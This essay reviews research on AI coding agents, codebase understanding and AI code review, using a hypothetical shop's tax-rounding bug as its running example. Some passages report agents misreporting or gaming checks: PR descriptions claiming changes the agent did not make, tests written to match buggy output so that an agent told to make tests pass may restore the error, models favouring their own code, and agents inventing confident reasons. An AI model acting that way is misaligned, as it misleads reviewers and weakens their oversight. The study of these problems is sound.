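Damage from a poorly reviewed change can take a long time to show. Suppose an agent working on gift subscriptions doesn't find the shop's rounding function and writes its own. The two functions give the same totals, every test passes, and a busy reviewer approves the PR without comment. A year later the tax rules change, and an engineer updates the original function without knowing about the second one. Customers with gift subscriptions then pay the wrong tax. The bug report will probably be linked to the tax update, so the earlier PR will still count as a success.

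Newman and colleagues found some signs that reviewers see more code of this kind. Among respondents, 39% said they now come across code that duplicates existing code more often, and 26% said less often, though this difference could be due to chance. For code that looks right but is subtly wrong, 40% said more often and 26% said less often, a difference less likely to be due to chance. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after the change had merged.

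## Do people lose their understanding of the codebase, and what does it cost?

The engineer who updated one of the shop's two rounding functions changed it correctly, but she didn't know the second one existed. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that this kind of knowledge is the main thing programmers produce, and that the code is secondary.

### Programs as theories

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world and why that part is written the way it is. When somebody asks for a new feature, they can see which existing feature it most resembles, and so where it belongs.

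At the shop, that would mean noticing that tax on a gift subscription works like tax on a gift card, so one function should round both. An engineer who lacks the theory can still write code that gives the right totals. But there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and Naur thought only people who have the theory can tell which ones fit the design and which will slowly wreck it.

His main evidence concerns a compiler. The group that wrote it agreed to help a second group extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored features those documents discussed at length and would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without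 the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code runs for years afterwards. This becomes clear when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to solve the problem afresh instead. He also held that newcomers to a living program have to work closely with people who already know it.

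That is a lot to conclude from two cases, a compiler and an industrial monitoring system. The monitoring system's long-serving fault-finders easily solved problems that defeated other programmers, even with the documentation and guidance from the producer's staff. It is more plausible to claim only that documents leave out things maintainers need and that recovering them takes a lot of work. If so, StrongDM's and OpenAI's plan to keep a team's understanding in specifications and rules will preserve only part of it.

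### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey studies software teams at the University of Victoria. Her paper *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) builds on Naur and distinguishes three problems by where they occur.

| Debt | Where it sits | What it makes difficult | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Code | Changing the system | Two functions round tax |
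| Cognitive | People | Predicting what a change will do | Nobody knows there are two |
| Intent | Missing or outdated documents | Telling what the system is supposed to do | No record says why the shop rounds once per order |

Each kind of debt can cause the others. For example, cognitive debt leads to technical debt when a team forgets it has a rounding function and writes a second one. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because agents can tidy code, but to increase cognitive and intent debt. Intent debt may be the hardest to fix. A team can clean up messy code next year, but by then the person who knew the reason for a decision may have forgotten it or left.

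Storey's best-known example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a term. In week seven or eight, one team got stuck because simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey discussed the problem with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together.

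A single case like this is weak evidence. Storey taught the course, diagnosed the problem after it had started, and concedes that the code might have been messy, so technical debt could explain much of what happened. There was no similar team without AI for comparison, and student projects also failed before coding agents existed. Storey also thinks the students were right to care most about quick feedback on their ideas, so the debt may even have been worth taking on, as Haldar argues for start-ups.

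Other engineers doubt that cognitive debt is a separate problem. Storey reports that Michael Würsch and others argue that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good tests already prevent it, so a team that loses track of its system has simply been undisciplined. Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI has made new code so easy to produce that a system can change faster than even a disciplined team can follow.

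Both sides can point to individual teams, but most of the available data don't measure how well a team knows its system. Researchers have studied individual skill and understanding of single changes much more carefully. An engineer can be excellent at Python without knowing what yesterday's PR did. She can also understand every PR she submits while nobody on the team knows how tax, refunds and subscriptions work together.

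### Learning a skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

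The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

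They also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the participant used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
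| Started with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

This is weak evidence for how to use AI, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own style. Those who asked follow-up questions might have scored well anyway.

The overall result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. It also doesn't seem limited to beginners. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin didn't compare agents with chat assistants, but they expect people to learn less with agents, because agents need fewer questions and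 composing a question makes people think.

The trial is only indirect evidence about a team's codebase. An engineer who has forgotten how Trio works can look it up, but can't look up why the shop rounds once per order if nobody recorded the reason.

Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They mostly handed over work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept design decisions for themselves. Several worried that relying on Claude would erode the coding skills they need to supervise it. One engineer explained that debugging by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant code and learning how the system works along the way, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Others weren't worried,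 including one who said they had lost skills but expected to be able to regain them if necessary.

The study recorded what people worried about losing but didn't measure whether they had lost it. Respondents were also answering their employer under their own names, and what they delegated in 2025 is out of date. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. But the more someone knew about the subject of the task, the more work Claude did per instruction. For an engineer who knows sales tax, forgetting some Python may therefore matter less than forgetting how the shop charges tax.

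### Understanding one change

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand code better if they wrote it themselves. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. Each participant was then asked to find errors that the researchers had planted in those two methods and in a ready-made version of the third.

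| Code | Planted errors found | Time spent looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Producing code with AI therefore gave people much of the understanding that comes from writing it. Both the hand-written and AI-assisted methods had passed the researchers' tests, so the tests didn't reveal the difference in understanding. People who kept most of the AI's lines and pasted the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. One participant had checked the AI's code only by running the tests, and called this "a problem for my future self".

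These were single methods, and participants searched them for errors soon after producing them. Some of the gap comes from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in hand-written methods and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted methods. They also used a chat assistant, which leaves more of the work to the person than an agent does.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, did test an agent, asking 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. All then answered questions about their code without being able to open it. The agent group scored more than 0.8 of a standard deviation lower, which researchers conventionally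 call a large effect.

Half the questions tested recall of details a maintainer can look up, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's code. The agent group also did worse on questions about what pieces of code were for, which matter more. But it showed no clear deficit on questions about how the website would behave if someone changed the code, which are the closest to what a maintainer has to work out. The experiment is better evidence that agent users don't know what is in their code than that they can't reason about it.

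It also raises a problem for the rule that authors must read their code. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. The seven also knew more about web programming to begin with, but they still averaged less than the chatbot group. Reading an agent's code may teach people less than writing their own, so an author who has followed Chromium's policy could still know the change less well than authors used to.

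Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller experiments with less clear results. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work in an existing codebase and found that AI improved their performance but not their understanding, though people who checked its work often understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people, but those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it.

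### A team's grasp of its system

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a working team, and most of the evidence is testimony. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) summarises a study by Ahmad of 621 diaries from 207 students on software projects. The students described skipping checks and accepting code without understanding how it worked, though some also used AI to help them understand the code. The study shows that these problems were not limited to Storey's team, but its participants were also students.

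*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest collection of accounts from professionals, drawn from 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources. Practitioners described engineers avoiding parts of the system they no longer trusted, newcomers with nobody to explain old decisions, and a few people ending up with all the difficult work. One wrote that an outage someone could once have fixed in ten minutes could become "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

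The 76 sources aren't 76 independent observations. The number of posts peaked in the month after Storey's first one, and many were responses to it, although Tavantzis and colleagues left out those that only repeated Storey's view. They also searched for people writing about lost understanding, so teams that had no such trouble would rarely appear, and they don't claim to estimate how common the problem is.

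The most convincing signs that people lose their understanding come from those with little reason to exaggerate. Lopopolo, who promotes agent-built software, often lost track of the state of his own product. At Anthropic, one employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer there said junior colleagues asked for help less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. The senior engineer used to learn from those conversations what everyone was working on. But about half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together.

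### What the loss costs

In the Oertel experiment, AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, a saving of about ten minutes. Searching the AI-assisted code for errors took 30 seconds longer. As a rough calculation for one person and one small piece of code, its author would have to come back to it about 20 times before the extra time cancelled out the saving.

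That calculation makes AI look worthwhile, but it leaves out the errors people missed. Each method had four planted errors, and participants missed an average of 0.46 per method in hand-written code and 0.8 in AI-assisted code, or about one extra missed error for every three AI-assisted methods. If that error refunds customers twice, the loss will far exceed the value of ten minutes' work. The calculation also assumes that the author is the person who returns to the code. A colleague who has never seen it would be slower still, but that was also true when people wrote everything by hand.

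Balepur and colleagues measured the effect of poorer understanding differently. After the quiz, their students had 20 minutes to add features to their own games, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did at least as well as the others, despite understanding its code less. Its first versions had been better, so less could go wrong. When the researchers adjusted for that advantage, the agent group did worse than the others. The benefit of better code roughly offset the harm from poorer understanding, at least in small games that were a couple of hours old.

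Larger projects may lose more than they gain from AI coding tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters' output jumped, but the gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The researchers estimate that the extra complexity helped to slow the projects down later.

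*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, found no such penalty. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI. Those who were given AI-assisted code worked about as fast as those given hand-written code, and their work was about as good.

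Both results can be right, because Borg and colleagues tested one feature, while He and colleagues followed projects over months in which one hasty change could build on another. Borg and colleagues' experiment has the stronger design, since projects that adopted Cursor may have differed from the rest in ways that matching can't remove. Both studies used AI tools from 2025 or earlier, and current agents write better code.

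However, neither study measures the cost of lost understanding. He et al. measured the code, so their findings concern what Storey calls technical debt. In the experiment, every developer in the second phase was new to the code, so nobody had any understanding to lose. The experiment shows that AI-assisted code isn't noticeably harder for a newcomer to extend. The shop needs to know how much slower its engineers will be next year when they work on AI-written code they merged this year than when they work on code they wrote themselves.

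### Keeping and measuring understanding

Teams already recommend ways to maintain understanding of the codebase, though it isn't yet clear whether people are losing it or what that costs. Most of these practices are older than AI, and the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed describe many variations. One practitioner has the agent quiz developers about the code it wrote and block the change until they can explain it. Another suggests that two colleagues retype a complicated algorithm together and discuss it as they go.

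| Practice | How the shop might do it | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a change aloud | The author tells a colleague how the tax fix works, how it could fail and why she chose it | The two people in the Anthropic trial who questioned the AI about its code scored 86% |
| Design records | One page says that the shop rounds once per order, why, and what it decided against | Naur's second group had extensive design documents and still misread the design |
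| Walkthroughs | An engineer explains refund code that a colleague's agent wrote | Recommendations only |
| Rotating ownership | The engineers responsible for payments and refunds swap every few months | Recommendations only |
| Counting who knows each area | Every quarter, the team checks that two people can explain each busy file | Recommendations only |

The last column is short because *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reported in November that no study had traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. On general grounds, design records have the strongest case, because they also help agents and take a few minutes to write when the decision is made. Walkthroughs and rotation are closest to Naur's advice that newcomers should work alongside people who know the program, but they take more time. A one-hour weekly walkthrough for the hypothetical team of eight uses eight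 person-hours a week, and an engineer who has just moved to the refund code will work slowly for a while.

Understanding of a codebase is harder to measure than it used to be. A team could once estimate who understood a piece of code by counting how many changes each engineer had made to it. That count is now a poor guide, because an engineer can submit thousands of AI-written lines without reading any. Some practitioners instead track how long the team takes to recover from failures, but recovery times also rise when the system grows or an experienced colleague leaves.

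*Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes testing engineers directly, without AI tools, by asking them to explain how part of the system behaves, predict what a change would do, and find a planted fault. Prediction should be the easiest to score. A team could ask each engineer what would happen to refunds if tax rounding moved to individual items, then make that change in a test copy and see who was right. The paper suggests comparing otherwise similar organisations that rely on AI to different degrees, to see whether heavier users take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures and whether poorer understanding accounts for the difference. This is a good design, but nobody has carried it out.

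### Can an agent explain the code when someone asks?

A sceptic could say that all this effort preserves an understanding people no longer need to keep in their heads. An agent can read the whole tax folder in a minute and answer repeated questions about it more readily than any colleague. People already use AI this way, including 42% of those surveyed at Anthropic, who used Claude every day to understand code. It also seems to help. *ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which people changing unfamiliar code succeeded more often with AI. One participant who worked through the task methodically with AI did very well, while another who handed over most of the writing at once got confused and failed.

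Naur's argument no longer shows that only people can hold a theory of a program. He argued that a theory depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, and compared this to recognising faces, tunes and the taste of wine. But computers now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down the rules. An agent may even do better than Naur's second group of compiler writers, because it can reread all the design documents before every change.

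But an agent is still limited to what the team has recorded. If nobody wrote down the reason for a decision, the agent may "invent a confident-sounding reason" when asked, as one practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues put it. Only an engineer who already knew the answer would notice. Storey similarly worries that AI-written documentation can make a team look as if it understands its system, which makes the debt harder to detect.

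Some teams skip the explanation and have the agent do the maintenance. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving a bug to the AI because no person could understand the code, then running tests on its fix. The study gives this approach an effectiveness rating of only 53.9% and notes that it makes the team more dependent on AI without improving their understanding of the code.

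Explanation on demand also depends on someone asking. Before she changed the tax rules, the shop's engineer could have asked an agent whether any other code rounded tax, and it would probably have found the second function in seconds. She didn't ask because she thought there was only one. The team could tell its agents to look for duplicates before every change, which would catch this mistake next time but wouldn't help with problems nobody has thought to tell them to look for.

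## Can AI review and tests replace a human reader?

An AI reviewer can check every PR for duplicate code, so the shop's engineer would not have had to think of asking whether another function also rounds tax. A colleague who reads the tax fix looks for mistakes too, but she also judges whether the shop needs the change and whether it fits the rest of the system. She learns how refunds work, and by approving the change she takes some responsibility for it. AI reviewers have become good at finding bugs, but the evidence on whether they can do the rest of her work is thinner and less favourable.

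### Finding bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, is the most informative test of current AI reviewers. It tested agents on 1,000 PRs from 98 open-source projects. Each PR had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had spotted half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were reported and fixed later. The agents could search the codebase and run the code, but weren't told there was a bug to find. The table shows how often an agent's five most serious findings included the bug.

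| Model | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

If these projects had used Opus 5 instead of human reviewers, they would have missed about a fifth of the bugs that the reviewers caught but found nearly two-thirds of those that the reviewers missed. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The best average across both columns rose quickly, from 47.7% in February to 71.9% in July.

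Yang and colleagues also report that people caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%. The researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so the 50% doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The test also leaves out any bug nobody has found yet.

AI looks much worse in *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark from November. The best systems that Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested found only about a third of known bugs, and they concluded that agents should help human reviewers but not decide what merges. However, their strongest model was the older GPT-5.2, and they either had it read the edits once or let it revise its own review. GPT-5 mini, which was in both tests, found 33.7% of the bugs in the November benchmark, all of which had escaped human review, and 33.4% of the missed bugs in the October one. The bugs and setups differed, so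 the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the two tests disagree mainly because they used different models.

Company code is harder for agents to review. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 PRs from two very large codebases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's PRs were visible in the edits themselves, compared with 46.1% in the open-source PRs. Finding the company's other bugs required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Agents also did worse on large PRs and on those that mixed several kinds of change.

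The agent opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Agents spent about 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching, so they share some of the weakness that Monperrus sees in human reviewers. Yang and colleagues would let AI review code alone only when the change is narrow and can do little harm, which is roughly how Meta uses RADAR.

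### False alarms

The October test counted only whether an agent found the known bug, so it provides little evidence of how often agents flag correct code. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 comments by AI reviewers and thought 60.7% of them identified real issues. Two of the researchers work for companies that sell AI review. The study also found that more than half of 518,000 merged PRs with an AI review had no human comment or commit after the review. The reviews may have been unhelpful, or nobody may have read them.

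False alarms matter most if the AI can block a merge. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

Suppose 5 of every 100 PRs at the shop contain a bug. An AI reviewer that catches all five but also rejects 30% of the correct PRs will block about 33, and engineers will soon learn to argue with the reviewer or ignore it. A reviewer that catches all five and rejects only 2% of the correct PRs will block about seven, so most of its objections will be right. A company that compares AI reviewers only by the bugs they find could therefore pick one that its engineers will come to ignore.

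Developers have adopted a much smaller share of AI code review suggestions than of human ones. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025 in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. That amounts to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people, but developers also rejected or ignored about 73,000 suggestions from agents.

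An unadopted suggestion isn't always wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received replies. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in 24% the developer fixed the problem a different way. The data also end before AI's rapid progress in 2026.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second reviewer is most useful if it misses different bugs from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If they always miss the same bugs, 30% still get through. The same reasoning applies to an agent that writes code and another that checks it.

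*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots, because they have similar designs, training data and training rewards. If the tax fix is written as though refunds never involve gift cards, a second copy of the model that wrote it may well miss the error. Teams often rely on such reviews. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents reviewed agent-written code 928 times, and 94% of those reviews were of the agent's own work.

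Different models also share mistakes, but not all of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors when they judged whether claims were true. For two reviewers that each miss a share p of bugs, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each reviewer misses 30% of bugs (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.25, both miss about 14%. A second reviewer would still roughly halve the number of missed bugs, but an independent one would catch more. This is only an illustration, because the 0.25 doesn't come from code review. Using models from different families lowered the correlation in that study but did not reduce the blind spot they shared.

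Experiments on whether code is better reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it mostly show that a stronger model makes a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models solved 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the submitted programs passed all the tests.

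| Model that wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's reviews improved GPT's programs more than GPT's own reviews did, which could be because Claude was a different model or because it was better at these problems. The second row supports the second explanation, since GPT's reviews made Claude's programs worse, fixing three wrong programs and breaking thirteen that had worked. A team with both models would have done at least as well by letting Claude write everything and skipping the review.

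In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work, a third of them code. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Yang and colleagues found no benefit from using different models either. Combining reviews from three different models caught 52.8% of the bugs that people had missed, and three reviews from one model caught 53.6%.

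Models may also overrate their own code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that when models didn't know who had written the code, any preference for their own came from surface style and disappeared once the researchers standardised it. A model that reviews code in a new session, without knowing who wrote it, should therefore be less biased, though it can still miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code.

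Starting fresh also doesn't help if the PR is misleading. One of the bugs in the October test came from Selenium, a tool for testing websites. A code comment and the PR description described what the code was supposed to do, and every model approved the line that failed to do it. Agents routinely write such comments and descriptions, so an agent that misunderstands its own code can mislead every AI reviewer.

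### Tests that only confirm the code

Tests can have the same problem. Suppose a customer buys three mugs at $9.99 each, with sales tax at 8.25%. The shop's accountants round tax once per order, which comes to $2.47. The agent's code rounds it on each mug, which comes to three times 82 cents, or $2.46.

If someone then asks an agent to write tests for this code, the agent may run it, see $2.46 and write a test that expects $2.46. The agent could test every line this way without revealing the mistake, because the tests record what the code does rather than what the shop wanted. If an engineer later corrects the rounding, the test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass may put the error back.

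A test based on the accountants' rule would check for $2.47 and fail immediately. The correct total has to come from outside the code, such as from a written specification, a past invoice or a person who knows the rule. Hidden test scenarios like StrongDM's stop agents from fitting their code to the tests, but somebody still has to know the correct total.

Tests written from the code are still useful for detecting accidental changes. If the shop's old code is correct, an agent can record the code's results for thousands of past orders and check that a tidier version gives the same results. This doesn't work for new code, which has no trusted behaviour to record.

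There is little direct evidence on how well agents' tests find bugs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of earlier research, concludes that even when AI-written tests run and pass, they detect faults less well than human-written ones. It relies partly on 2025 reports by companies that sell checking tools, so today's agents may do better.

### Does the change belong?

A change can be free of defects and still be one the organisation doesn't want. Human reviewers often find this out by asking the author questions. Zhong and colleagues classified the opening comments of review conversations by purpose. People reviewing human-written code used 31% of these comments to try to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something, compared with only 17% when they reviewed agent-written code. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out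 defects.

People may ask fewer questions about agents' code because there is no author who knows the answer. Reviewers also proposed a change without asking anything or naming a problem in 32.6% of comments on agent-written code, compared with 11.7% on human-written code. They seem to have been giving the agent instructions. But reviewers may also have had less to ask about because agents' PRs were simpler or had fuller descriptions. The study can't separate these explanations.

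Projects also seem less likely to merge PRs that only an AI has reviewed. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 PRs, 45.2% of those with only AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. Maintainers may not spend time reviewing PRs they never wanted, so the gap doesn't show that AI review puts people off a change.

An AI can partly check whether a change fits the rest of the system, since it can search the whole codebase in minutes. But Yang and colleagues found that people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at noticing severe bugs and reliability problems. Review by both is more useful than review by either alone.

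*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, July 2026) analysed 1.02 million PRs in 207 open-source projects as the projects moved from human reviewers to language models and then to agents. Some of the same researchers worked on the conversation study. In two of the three groups of projects, decisions became faster once agents took part in review, by 2.5 and 4.5 days per thousand lines of code. Review quality didn't improve.

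The study measured warning signs in the review process, not defects, so that result is less serious than it sounds. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's PRs. It applied to 16% of PRs that only people reviewed and 53% of those that involved an agent. Any project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will trigger this warning. Relying on one reviewer could still be a problem if that reviewer replaces colleagues who know different parts of the system.

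### Descriptions and work logs

Reviewers who can't ask the author what a change is for usually turn to the PR description, which the agent may also have written. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent-written PRs and classed 406 (1.7%) as seriously inconsistent. When they sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes the agent hadn't made.

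The true rate could be higher, because the researchers' automatic detector found only about half of the mismatches they had labelled by hand. But about a quarter of the PRs it flagged in that check were false alarms.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously inconsistent PRs and 80% of the others. The inconsistent PRs that merged took an average of 55.8 hours, about 3.5 times as long as the other merged PRs. That average is uncertain because only 115 inconsistent PRs merged, and a few very slow ones could have raised it. Many of the inconsistent PRs may also have been unfinished work. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent PRs, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether a PR contains any changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

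Software can catch a PR description that lists tests the PR doesn't contain. It is much harder for software to catch a change the organisation never asked for when the PR describes that change accurately.

A reviewer could learn more from the agent's work log, which records what the agent read, changed, ran and abandoned. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) list eleven things reviewers want to know and consider which of them a log can provide.

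| What the reviewer wants to know | What the log can show |
| --- | --- |
| Who or what wrote this? | The agent, the model and the instructions it received |
| Was the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw the failure before it started editing |
| Did anyone check it? | Which tests ran after the last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent altered them between runs |
| Why is it written this way? | The reasons the agent gave, which may not be right |
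| Does it need a specialist's judgement? | Nothing |

The log fully answers only the question in the first row. It gives partial evidence on most of the others, which a reviewer still has to interpret. Raw logs are often too long to read during a review, so Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item points to a step in the log. They would also label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, to separate it from the test results. They haven't yet tested whether this helps reviewers, but they plan to measure how often people approve incorrect changes with and without the summary.

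For the tax fix, the log would contain the engineer's request and show that the agent moved refunds to the new function without being asked. A reviewer would probably find that mistake faster in the log than in the code. But if she had asked for the wrong rounding rule, a reviewer could not find the mistake by comparing the agent's actions with her request, because the two would match.

### Learning and responsibility

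An AI reviewer can explain a team's rules to an author, but this was rare in the conversations Zhong and colleagues studied. People did it in 4% to 6% of their comments. Developers adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions in which people passed on such knowledge, a higher share than for any other kind, so authors seem to value it. An agent with access to a team's past decisions could probably do more of this teaching, but it can't replace what a human reviewer would have learned by reading the code. Comment counts don't measure that learning, since people can learn a lot from a change without writing anything.

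A company can still make someone responsible for code that only an AI has read. The engineer who requested the tax fix can agree to repair it if it breaks, just as a manager answers for other people's work, although she can hardly object to a mistake she hasn't seen.

Reviewers seem to care who will answer for the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of respondents wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written PR than a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% if AI had written the code and 14.6% if a person had. With AI-written code, respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence, and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. These answers don't show which evidence prevents failures.

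*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58.8% of agent-written PRs with a recorded review in open-source projects had only AI reviewers. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it studied, the share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written PRs by early 2026.

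It is less clear how independent that reading was. For 40.1% of agent-written PRs, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.
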